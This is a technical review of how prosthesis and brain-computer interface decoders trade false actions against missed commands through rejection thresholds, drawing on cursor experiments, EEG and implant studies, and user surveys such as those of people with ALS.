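A general-purpose language model can cause the same trouble when it is added after the decoder. *Neural Spelling* (2025) describes asking ChatGPT to repair sentences with the kinds of letter errors an EEG speller makes. Without information about which letters the decoder tended to confuse, ChatGPT sometimes wrote sentences far from the intended ones. The paper proposes training the language model on the decoder's typical mistakes. *EEG-to-Voice Decoding of Spoken and Imagined speech Using Non-Invasive EEG* (2025) found that more limited correction can help, for both two-second and four-second recordings.

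Implants record much better signals. The survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) describes a participant with electrodes inside the brain who used a speech and cursor interface at home for more than 3,800 hours, including idle time, and produced 1.96 million words at 56 words a minute. Word accuracy was 99.2% when the participant copied set sentences. In conversation, the participant rated 92% of sentences at least mostly correct, counting those corrected by hand. A system that mostly invented its sentences could not be this accurate.

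Language models still contribute a great deal to implanted decoders. *Brain2Speech-Net* (2026) notes that much of the improvement on a standard brain-to-text benchmark came from better language modelling, not from extracting more information from the brain. The accuracy figures also come from people who were trying to speak, so they do not show what an implanted decoder would output during a seizure, a daydream or a conversation the person is only listening to.

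A safer design would check the brain signal before the language model has any influence, and output nothing if the signal alone does not resemble attempted speech. Testing the same decoder on random noise would show whether the check works in the simplest case. Recordings of the person laughing, listening and thinking about other things would be a harder test, and closer to the signals the device will receive at home.

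## What rejection does to the control of prostheses and brain-computer interfaces

Tests on recorded signals leave out the person's reaction to a rejected command. When a prosthetic hand does not respond, its wearer may squeeze harder, wait or try another movement, and each of these changes the next signal the decoder receives. A recording stays the same whatever the decoder outputs, so a rejection rule that removes errors in these tests could still make a hand slower or more tiring to use.

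To find out how rejection affects control, researchers have to let people control something and measure how well they do. In several such tests with muscle signals, mostly using a cursor on a screen, rejection has helped. For brain signals, most of the evidence still comes from recordings, and the rest comes from a few people with implants.

### Measuring control

*Selective Classification for Improved Robustness of Myoelectric Control Under Nonideal Conditions* (Scheme, Englehart and Hudgins, 2011) responds to a puzzling finding in prosthesis research that accurate decoders did not necessarily make usable hands. Its decoder has a separate classifier for each pair of movements and can reject unfamiliar patterns. Five possible outcomes make ten pairs. If a hand keeps closing when its wearer wants the wrist to turn, a clinician can adjust the boundary between those two movements without changing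 the other nine boundaries.

This decoder was more accurate than nine others, both on the usual measure and in a leave-one-out analysis that Scheme and colleagues thought closer to real prosthesis use. But these accuracy scores don't show how well anyone could use the hand.

To measure control directly, researchers borrowed a task from the study of computer mice, in which people move a cursor to targets of different sizes at different distances. The main score is throughput:

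throughput = log₂(D/W + 1) / time

Here D is the distance to the target and W is its width. A target seven widths away has a difficulty of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Reaching it in three seconds gives a throughput of 1 bit per second, and reaching it in two seconds gives 1.5.

A false action lowers throughput because the person has to bring the cursor back, and a missed action lowers it because the cursor stands still. Throughput therefore measures both mistakes as lost time. It does not measure other harms, such as a spilled drink.

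Robertson and colleagues built on an earlier decoder that gives each guess a confidence score and rejects guesses that fall below a threshold set separately for each movement. In a real-time cursor task, people with and without amputations had higher throughput, took straighter paths and completed more trials with this decoder than with one that could not reject guesses. The amputees' results matter because most later tests of rejection used able-bodied volunteers.

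The earlier decoder left little room for adjustment because its best thresholds were already close to 1. Robertson and colleagues switched to a support vector machine, a classifier whose correct predictions are spread over a wider range of confidence. A small change to its threshold has less effect, so a clinician could tune it more finely for one wearer or one troublesome movement.

### The cursor experiment

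Twenty-four able-bodied people took part, eight of whom had used muscle control before. Each wore a cuff of eight electrodes on the forearm, which rested on the arm of a chair. Rotating the wrist moved the cursor up or down, and opening or closing the hand moved it sideways. Participants had ten seconds to reach each target and had to keep the cursor inside it for one second.

Everyone first attempted 48 targets without rejection, then did seven more blocks of 48 with rejection thresholds from 0.50 to 0.80 in random order. The table lists the thresholds at which each measure was significantly better than without rejection.

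| Measure | Thresholds that did better than no rejection |
|---|---|
| Throughput | All seven |
| Time per target | All seven |
| Directness of the path | All seven |
| Times the cursor left the target again | 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 |
| Distance travelled while trying to stop | 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 |
| Share of targets reached in time | None |

Rejection made people faster and more precise, but no single threshold significantly increased the number of targets they reached.

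Throughput was highest at thresholds between 0.60 and 0.75. Precision measures were best above 0.70, so the thresholds that gave the straightest paths did not always give the fastest control. At 0.80, many participants found the cursor sluggish or could not get it to start. As the threshold rose, a smaller share of the rejected guesses was wrong, so each further increase blocked more correct commands for every error it prevented.

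Robertson and colleagues also sorted the errors by cause. Participants caused some, for example by steering straight through the target, or apparently by tensing the opposite muscle as a brake, which sent the cursor backwards or sideways. The team attributed the rest to noise or misclassification. Rejection reduced both kinds, but only the second kind correlated clearly with throughput (−0.39). The gain in throughput therefore probably came mostly from blocking noise and misclassified signals.

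The block without rejection always came first, so participants had more practice by the time they tried any of the thresholds, which may account for part of the improvement. Practice is a poor explanation for the advantage of 0.60–0.75 over 0.50, though, because those blocks came in random order. The eight experienced users showed the same pattern as the beginners, although people who have used muscle control before can still get better at a particular task.

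*Toward an Enhanced Understanding of Rejection in Pattern Recognition-Based Myoelectric Control* (Robertson, 2019) describes another experiment, which avoids this problem by comparing people who had rejection with people who did not. Rejection again improved control. The two groups learned to predict and adapt to their controllers in much the same way, so filtering out poor signals did not seem to stop users from learning to produce better ones.

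The cursor task could understate how much rejection helps in daily life. Participants wanted the cursor to move almost all the time, so the task hardly measures false actions in the idle state, where rejection should be most useful. The task could also understate the harm of rejection, because a rejected command only left the cursor where it was, which is less serious than a prosthetic hand failing to let go.

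### Blocking the right commands

A threshold that blocks mostly wrong guesses will annoy people less than one that blocks mostly right ones. Iwai and Wang's recordings from film sensors on the forearm show how much detectors can differ in this. Iwai and Wang tested how well three detectors blocked untrained movements, and also worked out how many of the rejected intended movements the decoder would have misclassified anyway. The figures below are estimates per 100 intended movements, based on their reported averages.

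| Detector | Rejected | Would have been wrong | Would have been right | Right commands lost per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one "yes" | 14.5 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 0.9 |
| High entropy | 32.3 | 12.0 | 20.3 | 1.7 |
| Boundary around training data | 28.7 | 4.6 | 24.1 | 5.2 |

The last column is also the break-even cost ratio for intended movements.

The boundary method did little better than chance at picking out wrong guesses. The standard decoder was right 84.5% of the time without a detector, so rejecting movements at random would have lost about 5.5 right commands per error prevented. The boundary method raised accuracy on accepted movements only to 84.7%, compared with 90.0% for the "exactly one yes" rule and 93.0% for entropy. Yet it was the best of the three at ignoring elbow movements, which shows that a detector can be good at recognising unfamiliar signals and still be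 nearly useless for ambiguous ones.

### Changing from one movement to another

Muscle decoders make many of their mistakes when the person changes movements. Someone who goes from gripping to turning the wrist passes through muscle states that match neither movement, and the decoder may briefly select a third, such as opening the hand. Training recordings usually contain only separate movements held steady, so decoders are rarely trained on these transitions.

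Raghu, MacIsaac and Scheme (2023), in *Decision-change Informed Rejection Improves Robustness in Pattern Recognition-based Myoelectric Control*, recorded 43 able-bodied people changing between six movements and rest in all 42 possible ways. A motion sensor tracked the hand to show when each change began and ended. The team then used the recordings to compare eight existing methods of cleaning up a decoder's output with two new ones. Their most successful method raises the rejection threshold whenever the decoder changes its answer, then gradually lowers it again:

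threshold = 0.4 + 0.589 × exp(−n/30)

Here n is the number of windows since the last change, and a new window starts every 16 milliseconds. The threshold is 0.989 right after a change, drops to about 0.62 after half a second, and then keeps falling towards 0.4. If the decoder settles on a new movement with a confidence of 0.8, the hand starts to move after 12 windows, or about a fifth of a second.

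A single stray window can move the hand only if the decoder is almost certain of its answer. Returning to the original answer also counts as a change, so the original command has to pass the raised threshold too. As a result, the hand mostly stays still when the decoder keeps switching between answers.

This method produced fewer unwanted third movements during changes between movements than a fixed threshold did, and about as many errors during steady contractions, but it responded slightly more slowly. Taking a majority vote over recent windows also slowed the response, without noticeably reducing the third movements. Raghu and colleagues' method helped least with linear discriminant analysis, the standard classifier for prostheses, because that classifier often assigns high confidence even to wrong classifications.

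They also tried rejecting windows that looked unlike the training data. This produced the fewest wrong movements during steady contractions, but total errors, which include intended movements that the decoder missed, rose by more than 40%. The participants' muscle signals during continuous movement differed from those in the tidier training recordings, so the detector rejected many intended commands as unfamiliar.

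In these tests, rejecting a window meant stopping. Robertson and colleagues suggest that continuing the previous motion may sometimes be better. If someone is turning a key, stopping because of one unclear window interrupts the turn needlessly. But continuing takes the wrist too far if the unclear window comes as the person tries to stop. A device would need to distinguish these cases, and they propose motion sensors or cameras that could help show whether the person is stopping or changing movements. They did not test either idea.

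A decoder can also replace a bad guess instead of withholding it. Amsuess (2014) developed a system that detects and corrects its own mistakes, and it estimated movements better than earlier error-removal methods. According to Robertson and colleagues, a network of this kind that also uses earlier outputs prevented more errors than rejection alone.

No published trials seem to compare prostheses with and without rejection in people's homes. Iwai and Wang's January 2026 study still used nine healthy people sitting upright in a laboratory. Home trials would be particularly useful because slipped electrodes and unusual arm positions increase both the errors a threshold could prevent and the good commands it might block.

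### Brain switches that wait

Prosthesis wearers can relax their arms when they don't want the hand to move, but people can't relax their brains in the same way, so a brain-computer interface has to distinguish commands from everything else the person thinks about.

In *A Brain-Controlled Switch for Asynchronous Control Applications*, Mason and Birch (2000) report what they describe as the first extensive evaluation of a switch that stays idle until the person wants to use it. In theory, an interface that prompts people for commands could also wait for its user, if the person turned it on before each command and off afterwards. Mason and Birch considered this too burdensome, and the interface would still need to recognise the signal for "on" among the person's other brain activity.

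They tested their switch on recordings from five able-bodied men who watched two balls moving on a screen. In some periods, the men made a quick, unusual movement of the right index finger whenever they chose, and in others they kept still and watched. The switch looked for slow changes in the EEG, at one to four cycles a second, and made 16 decisions a second.

Depending on the participant and the threshold, the switch detected 38–81% of movements, with false positives in 0.3–11.6% of idle decisions. At 960 decisions a minute, that is 3 to 111 false positives per idle minute. For the participant with the best results, the switch detected 60% of movements with about 15 false positives a minute, or 81% with about 58. These figures exclude the man with the worst results, a classical guitarist for whom the finger movement may have been too familiar.

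Most of the false decisions were clustered in fewer than 30% of the idle periods, so the switch could go several seconds without one. It might also have detected more movements in practice, because Mason and Birch counted a detection only if it coincided exactly with the finger movement.

Other features of the test made it easier than everyday use. The men physically moved their fingers, which someone with paralysis could not do, and they paid attention to a screen throughout. The idle recordings also excluded periods with eye or finger movements.

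How researchers test the idle state can greatly change the results. Mason and Birch ran an older detection method on the same recordings and got false positives in about 30% of idle decisions, compared with 3% in an earlier evaluation. The earlier test made one decision per idle period, based on four seconds of signal, whereas a responsive switch has to decide many times a second from shorter stretches. Its participants were also not paying attention while idle, which may have made the idle state easier to recognise.

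Borisoff, Mason and Birch (2006) report in *Brain interface research for asynchronous control applications* that the same laboratory's switches detected 73% of commands on average, with a false positive rate of 2%. If that rate applies to each decision and the switches still made 16 decisions a second, they would produce about 19 false positives every idle minute. This is a clear improvement, but few people would tolerate a light switch or a wheelchair that turned on by mistake this often.

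### Answering "unknown"

Another approach is to let the decoder abstain. *Asynchronous BCI and Local Neural Classifiers* (Millán and Mouriño, 2003) describes an interface that recognises three mental tasks. Each user picks the three from a list that includes relaxing, imagining a hand movement, picturing a spinning cube and doing subtractions. Every half second, the decoder outputs one of the three tasks, or "unknown" if its confidence is too low.

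In tests with about 15 people, the interface was typically right at least 70% of the time, wrong less than 5% of the time and answered "unknown" the other 20–25%. Most people reached this level after a few days of practicing for about half an hour a day. At two answers a second, an error rate just under 5% still allows up to six wrong answers per minute of active use.

Millán and Mouriño added safeguards to a keyboard that people operated with a brain-computer interface. Each letter took three choices. The software made a choice only after the decoder produced the same output three times in a row, and then waited 3.5 seconds in case the person wanted to undo it. Trained users needed 22 seconds per letter on average, including corrections. When the team relaxed these rules, one person needed only 7 seconds, so most of the waiting came from the safeguards, not the decoder.

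Millán and Mouriño also meant the "unknown" answer to cover the idle state. They did not train the decoder to recognise idleness, but expected it to answer "unknown" when the user was doing none of the three tasks. They give no false-action rate for such periods. They may have been too optimistic, because a decoder that divides probability among only three tasks can give one of them a high probability even when the user's thought resembles none of them.

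Rejection had a different effect when the same interface drove a small robot. The robot continued its current behaviour until it received a new command, so if it was moving forward when the interface returned "unknown", it kept going. This was reasonably safe because the robot used its own sensors to avoid obstacles.

### Thresholds and trained idle classes

A designer can also record the person at rest and train the decoder to recognise idleness. *Pattern Rejection Strategies for the Design of Self-Paced EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces* uses recordings of imagined movements to compare three ways of keeping an interface idle. Adding a class for signals to reject worked best, followed by a separate rejection classifier and then confidence thresholds.

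This result favours training on examples of idleness over relying on confidence alone, but only for idle signals that resemble the examples. Robertson and colleagues consider it impractical to train a muscle decoder on extra movements that it should ignore, so another check has to handle signals the designer did not record. Liu, Li and colleagues' two-stage interface combines the two approaches.

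Thresholds can still separate good guesses from bad ones among intended commands. Ganeshkumar, Ang and So (2017), in *Reject option to reduce false prediction rates for EEG-motor imagery based BCI*, applied the idea to imagined movements. *Robust Motor Imagery Tasks Classification Approach Using Bayesian Neural Network* (2023) tests an adaptive threshold on public recordings. On one dataset with two possible commands, the rejected guesses were right 50% of the time, which is chance level. Every 100 rejections blocked about 50 errors and 50 correct commands, which is worthwhile when a false action is worse than a missed one.

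Some false actions have a known cause that a designer can target. Sights and sounds can change the EEG over the brain's movement areas in ways that look like an imagined movement. *An EEG-based asynchronous MI-BCI system to reduce false positives* (2022) describes a rehabilitation interface that also monitors electrodes elsewhere on the scalp. If the change is stronger at those electrodes, it probably came from something the person saw or heard, and the interface can reject it. In rehabilitation, false actions could also encourage the brain to relearn a movement wrongly.

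*Enhancing brain-machine interface (BMI) control of a hand exoskeleton using electrooculography (EOG)* (2014) shows how false actions affect a physical device. Participants wore a motorised frame that closed their hand when they imagined closing it. When a green square told them to close the hand, it closed by 64% of its full range on average. When a red square told them not to, it still closed by 36%, often exceeding the experimenters' safety limit of 25%. When participants could also use eye movements for control, unwanted closing fell to 12%, while intended closing fell only to 61%. The second signal thus prevented most of the unwanted movement with little loss of intended movement, which a stricter threshold on the EEG alone might not have done.

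The number of commands a decoder rejects also depends on the person's skill. *Neural correlates of user learning during long-term BCI training* follows a man who learned to control an interface by imagining hand or foot movements. He was preparing for the Cybathlon, a contest for people with disabilities who use assistive technology. During his 2019 training, the decoder rejected 17.8% less of his brain signal and its accuracy improved. Rejection had not risen significantly when he returned after a break of about a year. A threshold that frustrates a beginner may therefore suit the same person a few months later.

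### Decoding spoken words

Kim, Ko and Lee (2025), in *Confidence-Aware Neural Decoding of Overt Speech from EEG*, tested abstention on a larger set of commands. Healthy adults each completed about 1,300 trials, in which they either rested or said one of twelve words or phrases aloud, such as "water", "pain" and "help me". The decoder averaged the outputs of 32 small networks and abstained when the entropy was too high. To avoid overstating the decoder's performance, the team kept neighbouring trials together when splitting the data, so that it was never tested on signals recorded moments after its training examples.

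All the results come from recordings. The decoder was right 70.9% of the time when it decoded every trial and 87.0% of the time when it decoded only the half with the highest confidence.

For 1,000 attempts, those figures work out as follows:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 709 | 291 | 0 |
| Answers the most confident half | 435 | 65 | 500 |

Abstaining prevents 226 errors but blocks 274 correct answers, so it is worthwhile if a wrong word is more than about 1.2 times as bad as no word. A wrong word is easily that much worse if it could make the device call an ambulance when someone wanted the toilet. But the person would have to repeat themselves half the time, and more than one in eight of the answers the device gave would still be wrong.

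With an error limit of 15%, doubling the number of networks to 64 only increased the share of trials the decoder could answer from 52% to 55%. Abstention affected the words fairly evenly, with average acceptance rates between 45% and 56%. The remaining confusions were mostly between words that sound alike or use similar mouth movements.

The study does not show how well the decoder would work for the people who need it. The participants could speak normally, and their brain signals while talking may differ from those of someone who can only attempt to speak. Rest was also only one of 13 equally common classes, so the reported accuracy is little guide to how many words the decoder would produce while its user sat silently.

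### Implants and the idle state

Implanted electrodes make the idle problem much easier. Candrea and colleagues report in their preprint that their participant's implant detected 97.8% of attempted clicks. A click came 0.48 seconds after he began trying to grasp. The implant made about six false clicks an hour (0.101 a minute), while comparable scalp systems make at least 30 and miss far more commands.

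In other implants, avoiding mistakes can make detection much slower. According to Candrea and colleagues, an implant that records from inside a blood vessel was 97.4% accurate when it took 2.5 seconds to detect a click, but only about 82% accurate when it took 0.9 seconds. An earlier implant on the surface of the brain was 87–91% accurate with a one-second delay, counting both correctly detected and correctly withheld clicks.

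Candrea and colleagues measured their rate of false activations in a laboratory while the participant was spelling. At that rate, a device that called a caregiver and ran for 22 hours a day would make about 133 false calls daily.

*Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (Vansteensel, Leinders and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman with ALS who could barely move and who used a brain implant at home for almost seven years. She could spell words or call a caregiver by attempting to move her right hand. In 2020, the researchers added a night mode so that she could ask for medication or for help clearing her airway. For the next 11 months, she used the system for 20 to 24 hours a day, mainly to call for help.

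The home recordings do not show how many false calls occurred, because she had asked the team not to log the system's accuracy. But she and her caregivers kept using it around the clock for almost a year, which suggests that false calls were rare enough to tolerate.

The caregivers could also check each call by asking her yes-or-no questions, which she answered by moving the corner of her mouth. About six years after the operation, the implant's accuracy during research visits began to fall, probably because the disease was damaging her brain. Her mouth movements became harder to read around the same time, and her caregivers could no longer tell whether she had called them on purpose. She stopped using the implant at night in October 2022 and altogether by March 2023.

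## How people judge false and missed actions

The woman who called her caregivers through a brain implant kept using it at night for about two years, although it made mistakes. Engineers can count a device's mistakes, but how bad each one is depends on the device's users. People who argue for inaction by default assume that a false action is usually worse for users than a missed one. Experiments, surveys and interviews support this for many situations, but for some tasks most people would prefer a device that acts on uncertain signals.

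### Photographs and emails

Virtual and augmented reality headsets often accept commands from bare-hand gestures. When a headset may have misread a gesture, it can show a prompt that lets the wearer clarify. *XR Input Error Mediation for Hand-Based Input* (Lin et al., 2023) compared three designs for this prompt. With "accept by default", the command goes ahead unless the wearer cancels it. With "reject by default", nothing happens unless the wearer confirms. With "no default", the wearer has to choose.

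The team analysed 204 responses to an online survey and had 18 people try the designs in virtual reality. The scenarios included sending an email and taking photographs of mountains, fireworks and a wedding, so that the consequences of each error varied.

When a false action mattered little and a missed one mattered a lot, 56–57% of people preferred accept by default. Someone photographing fireworks might want this because an extra photograph is easy to delete but a firework is gone in seconds. At the wedding, where both errors mattered a lot, 47% of survey respondents preferred reject by default. Most people wanted to explicitly confirm sending an email.

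The preference for accept by default is a clear exception to the premise that false actions are worse, but it fits the cost threshold, which falls when misses are the more serious error. The wedding result is harder to interpret. If the two errors were equally bad, their severity alone would give no reason to favour rejection, so the people who chose it may have thought an unwanted photograph was worse than a missing one. But they were less than half of the respondents, and in virtual reality ten of the 18 participants (56%) preferred no default at the wedding. That result is compatible with a true share from about 31% to 78%, and the differences in how participants ranked the designs were not statistically significant.

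More than 40% of people preferred something other than the most popular default. A single setting for everybody would therefore disappoint many customers, even if the manufacturer knew exactly what they were using the device for.

### Recovering from an error

Which error people prefer may also depend on how much time and thought each takes to correct. Lafreniere, Jonker and colleagues (2021) studied both factors in *False Positives vs. False Negatives*.

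It makes sense to consider false actions and missed commands separately, because the time needed to correct an error can be only part of the time lost. A missed command happens while the person is attending to the device, whereas a false action may interrupt them in the middle of a sentence. Suppose it takes two seconds to undo a false action and two seconds to repeat a missed command. If the person needs another three seconds after the false action to remember what they were writing, they lose 2.5 times as much time as they would from the missed command.

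Recovering from an error may be much harder for someone with a disability than for a volunteer in an online survey. A volunteer whose gesture fails can repeat it at once or pick up a phone, but a person who can barely move may need over a minute for another attempt and have no other way to ask for help. The volunteers also judged particular moments, such as a wedding, while a prosthesis wearer has to put up with unprompted movements all day. It would therefore be a mistake to choose the default for a medical device from the percentages in Lin and colleagues' survey. Their broader finding, that preferences change with the task, probably applies to disabled users, because the consequences of each error differ between tasks for them too.

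### Accidental exits from standby

In *What would brain-computer interface users want?*, Huggins, Wren and Gruis (2011) surveyed 61 people with ALS by telephone. They asked, among other things, how often an interface could accidentally leave standby mode and still be useful. Huggins, Moinuddin and colleagues later surveyed 40 people with spinal cord injuries.

| | People with ALS | People with spinal cord injuries |
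|---|---|---|
| Accidental exits from standby | At most one every 2–4 hours | At most one every 4 hours |
| Commands recognised correctly | At least 90% | 90% |
| Typing speed | At least 15–19 letters a minute | More than 20 letters a minute |

The figures for standby and accuracy would each satisfy 84% of the respondents with ALS, and the typing speed would satisfy 72%.

These answers suggest that people are much less tolerant of errors when they are not using the device. Someone typing 15–19 letters a minute with 90% accuracy would get 90–114 letters wrong in an hour. The same person might accept only one accidental exit every two to four hours, at least 180 times fewer errors. But a wrong letter is easy to delete, and people expect some errors while typing. The accuracy question also combined missed commands with misread ones, so the answers do not show how respondents would weigh one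 against the other.

A limit of one accidental exit from standby every two to four hours is demanding. Candrea and colleagues' implant made about six false clicks an hour, which would be 12 to 24 times the limit if a single click ended standby.

A device can require several commands in a row before it leaves standby. Huggins and colleagues considered a speller with 36 choices that makes five selections a minute and leaves standby after two particular selections in a row. If the selections are random while the person is idle, the speller makes 1,200 of them in four hours, and each consecutive pair has a 1 in 1,296 chance of matching the exit sequence. That gives an average of 0.93 accidental exits, and Huggins and colleagues calculated a 23% chance of more than one. In their own unpublished tests, four exits occurred in six hours, about three times the calculated average, although six hours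 is a short test. By the same arithmetic, requiring a third selection would reduce accidental exits to about one every 156 hours, but the person would also have to get three selections right to leave standby.

Few people had used a brain-computer interface when these surveys took place, so respondents mostly had to imagine what they would tolerate. Huggins and colleagues warn that performance that sounds acceptable over the telephone might be unacceptable in daily use. In the spinal cord injury survey, what people want from standby may also conflict with what they want the device for. Respondents ranked emergency communication as their top priority, and a device should almost never miss a command to make an emergency call.

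### Calling for help at night

The woman with the call-button implant had to make this trade-off in practice. In *Implanted brain-computer interface functionality during nighttime in late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, Leinders, Aarnoutse and colleagues first applied her daytime decoders to recordings from 17 nights when she was not using the device. The decoders would have produced 245 false clicks and 13 false calls an hour, or about 104 calls in an eight-hour night. Her brain signals were stronger and more variable at night, so decoders that worked well during the day were not suited to them.

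The team therefore designed a night mode around a pattern that was unlikely to occur by chance. Her eyes were closed with medical tape at night, so she followed the rhythm of her ventilator instead of a screen. To make a call, she tried to move her hand during one four-second breathing cycle, rested during the next, and repeated this about 11 times, which took roughly a minute and a half.

Her caregivers kept track of which calls she had intended, and every morning they asked whether any attempts had failed. Over 337 nights, they recorded the following:

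| | Share of nights | Average number on those nights |
|---|---|---|
| Successful calls | 58% | 2.3 |
| Missed calls | 15% | 2.4 |
| False calls | 8% | Not reported |

Some nights are counted in more than one row. On 79% of nights, there were no errors. The averages imply about 450 successful calls and 120 missed ones, so roughly one attempt in five failed.

In April 2021, the team tried to reduce missed calls by lowering the number of required cycles from 12 to 11, and then to 10. The night after the second change, the implant made two false calls. The team went back to 11 cycles because the woman cared more about avoiding false calls than missed ones.

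Her preference for the stricter setting is weaker evidence than it seems that false actions are worse than missed ones. She was missing about 0.36 calls a night on average, so the looser setting could have prevented at most that many. If two false calls a night had been typical of the looser setting, it would have been worth using only if a missed call was more than about five times as bad as a false one. She could therefore have considered a missed call three or four times as bad and still been right to choose the stricter setting. A single night is too little to establish the rate of false calls, but any stated preference between error rates depends on how many errors of each kind a setting produces as well as on how bad each error is.

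### Trust in a prosthetic hand

Prosthesis users tend to describe the problem as one of trust. Jabban, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022) surveyed 37 adults and interviewed 15 for *Experience of adults with upper-limb difference and their views on sensory feedback*. One interviewee said he did not always wear his prosthesis because a hand that was "90 or 95% reliable" still failed sometimes, and he had to keep second-guessing it. If each movement works 95% of the time, a task that needs ten movements will go wrong about 40% of the time.

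Interviewees often said they valued reliability more than extra functions. In the survey, people worried about safety when holding babies and shaking hands, and the most common errors involved dropping or crushing objects. These complaints do not distinguish false actions from missed ones, since someone might drop a cup because the hand opened unprompted or because it never closed firmly enough.

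*Neuromusculoskeletal Arm Prostheses* has clearer evidence about false actions. Middleton and Ortiz-Catalan (2020) interviewed three Swedish men whose prosthetic arms attach to the bone and receive signals from electrodes implanted in their muscles. All three remembered electrical interference making the hand move erratically when they used their earlier electrodes, which sat on the skin. One had dropped things when he walked past a stove. Another said he would never have carried a glass of wine before, but now trusted the arm enough to do so because "It's me who has control."

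All three had already worn bone-anchored arms with electrodes on the skin, so a more comfortable attachment does not explain the difference. Other changes might, since two of the men had also had nerves rerouted to new muscles, and all three later received artificial touch sensations through the implant. Their expectations changed too. When one man's old prosthesis opened by itself, he accepted this as a limitation of the electrodes, but when the new one did so, he treated it as a malfunction and went to the engineers. People may therefore tolerate false actions less as devices improve, and a survey of today's users could underestimate how strict future users will be.

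*Users' and therapists' perceptions of myoelectric multi-function upper limb prostheses* (Franzke, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2019) reports complaints about both false and missed actions. Four of the study's 15 users had tried a hand with a trained decoder, for 10 to 50 hours each. They found it faster and more natural than direct control when it worked. But pressure on the socket, or its movement against the skin, could make the hand move involuntarily, and the users considered the hand too unreliable for daily life.

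Users of direct control complained mainly that some commands were hard to produce. To switch grips, they had to make a special contraction, such as tensing two opposing muscles at once. Many described this as slow, unreliable and exhausting. One said that if a contraction took a lot of effort, they might do it once or twice, but "I won't do it a third time". Many turned their trunk or shoulder to position the hand instead of switching its function, or did the task with their other hand.

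### When the device does not respond

These complaints support the objection that defaulting to inaction also takes control away from the person when it happens repeatedly. The man with the wine glass valued deciding when the hand opens. A hand that stays shut when he tries to open it would take that decision from him, just as a hand that opens by itself would.

Some misses are also much worse than others because people lose patience. If someone gives up after two failed attempts and the device rejects 30% of attempts at random, it will fail to carry out 9% of that person's commands. If it rejects half of all attempts, the figure is 25%. Rejections with a lasting cause, such as a shifted electrode, would make consecutive failures more common.

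In *Effect of Motion-Gesture Recognizer Error Pattern on User Workload and Behavior*, Katsuragawa, Kamal and Lank examined a way to prevent repeated misses. A device starts with a strict threshold but also applies a looser one to consecutive movements, so a second attempt is easier to accept. If the device accepted 70% of first attempts and 95% of second ones, only 1.5% of commands would fail twice, instead of 9%. To study the effect on workload and acceptance, they simulated the recogniser and held its recognition rate constant, since users might react to the pattern of errors as well as their number. A wearable device using this method could mistake two scratches in a row for a repeated attempt at a command.

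People can stop using a device they find too much trouble. Franzke and colleagues cite rejection rates of up to 23% for muscle-controlled hands, and Huggins and colleagues cite abandonment rates of up to 75% for some assistive devices. According to Jabban and colleagues, the rate for arm prostheses has not fallen significantly in the last decade, despite considerable technical progress.

An unresponsive decoder is only one possible reason people give up their prostheses. Caldas, Matos and colleagues (2026), in *Redefining Prosthetic Needs*, reviewed 31 studies with 4,885 participants and found that weight, discomfort and poor fit also lead people to do so. Changing the decoder's threshold would not fix these problems. Wear time is also a poor measure of how well a prosthesis responds, because some people wear one without using it much. Chadwell and colleagues found no correlation between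 how long people wore their prostheses and how much they used them.

People may blame themselves for missed actions. If a prosthetic hand opens unprompted, the wearer can see the error, but if it stays still, they may not know whether the decoder rejected a good signal or they produced a bad one. One of Franzke and colleagues' interviewees, who had trouble tensing both muscles together, said that they just couldn't get it under control. They were describing a difficult contraction, not a decoder's threshold, but a strict threshold could easily give people the same impression. People who blame themselves may practise harder instead of reporting a fault, and engineers would then hear more about false actions than about missed ones.

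### Costs for other people

False actions can affect people other than the user. Leinders and colleagues point out that every false call at night wakes both the user and a caregiver. The woman and her care team considered a false call on one night in 12 acceptable, but her caregivers became reluctant to rely on the system when false calls increased.

The caregivers' reaction matters because false calls can lead to missed ones. The woman averaged about 1.3 successful calls a night, or 16 every 12 nights. There was one false call in the same period, so about 94% of calls were genuine. If there had been two false calls every night, only 40% would have been genuine. A tired caregiver who knows that most calls are false may respond more slowly, leaving a person who needs their airway cleared to wait even though the decoder detected the call correctly.

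People other than the owner may have no say in how a device is set up. A voice assistant that wakes by mistake may record a visitor who never agreed to use it. A wristband that accidentally answers a phone call, as Eddy and colleagues imagine, could let the caller overhear everyone in the room. An owner who adjusts the threshold for their own convenience has little reason to consider these people, so the manufacturer may need to set a minimum.

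### Who sets the threshold

One reply to the objection about refusal is to let users choose how cautious their device should be. Two people with implants have already done so, in opposite directions. Candrea and colleagues' participant asked for a more sensitive speller and accepted more false clicks, while the woman with the night mode accepted more misses to avoid false calls. Both choices make sense because a false call wakes two people while a false letter disturbs nobody, so a single threshold would not have suited both devices.

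Choosing well requires some experience of the alternatives. The woman could compare 11 cycles with 10 because she had tried both and her caregivers had recorded what happened. Someone setting a device for the first time knows only what the clinician tells them and perhaps how annoying the last few errors were. A rare but serious error might not occur during a week's trial.

It is much harder to consult someone who can barely communicate. Once the woman's yes-or-no answers became hard to read, her caregivers could not reliably log her calls, and they stopped trying in April 2022. She kept using the night mode at her own request until October, but by then nobody could measure its errors or easily ask her whether the balance between false and missed calls was still right. If a device is the person's main means of communication, a threshold that is too high may also prevent them from complaining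 about it.

Relatives and caregivers can speak for the person, but they have their own interests, such as sleeping through the night. They may also change the message unintentionally. In the ALS survey, caregivers relayed the answers of almost half the respondents. These respondents rated every feature as less important than the others did, and those who could not speak to the caregiver gave the lowest ratings. Huggins and colleagues suggest that people may accept less from a device as their impairment increases, but the groups did not differ significantly in the performance they wanted.

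It would make sense to ask someone with a progressive disease early, while they can still explain what they want, and again whenever the device or their condition changes. The answer should be in terms they can judge, such as how many false calls a month they would accept to avoid one missed call. Recording only the threshold would be of little use after the team retrains the decoder, because the same threshold could then produce a very different mix of errors.

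## When doing nothing is dangerous

Even with a threshold that suits the user, the argument for inaction by default holds only if they can wait safely and try again. This is nearly always true of someone moving a cursor, but not of someone whose wheelchair has stopped halfway across a road.

### Three conditions for safe inaction

Doing nothing is safe if the situation stays stable while the device waits, the person can try again before any harm occurs, and somebody notices that the device isn't responding.

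A cursor on a screen meets all three conditions. An unsent email is still there a minute later, and the user is looking at the screen and can try again at once. A prosthetic hand resting on a table also meets them. If the hand is holding a full glass, stability depends on whether the grip lasts without a command.

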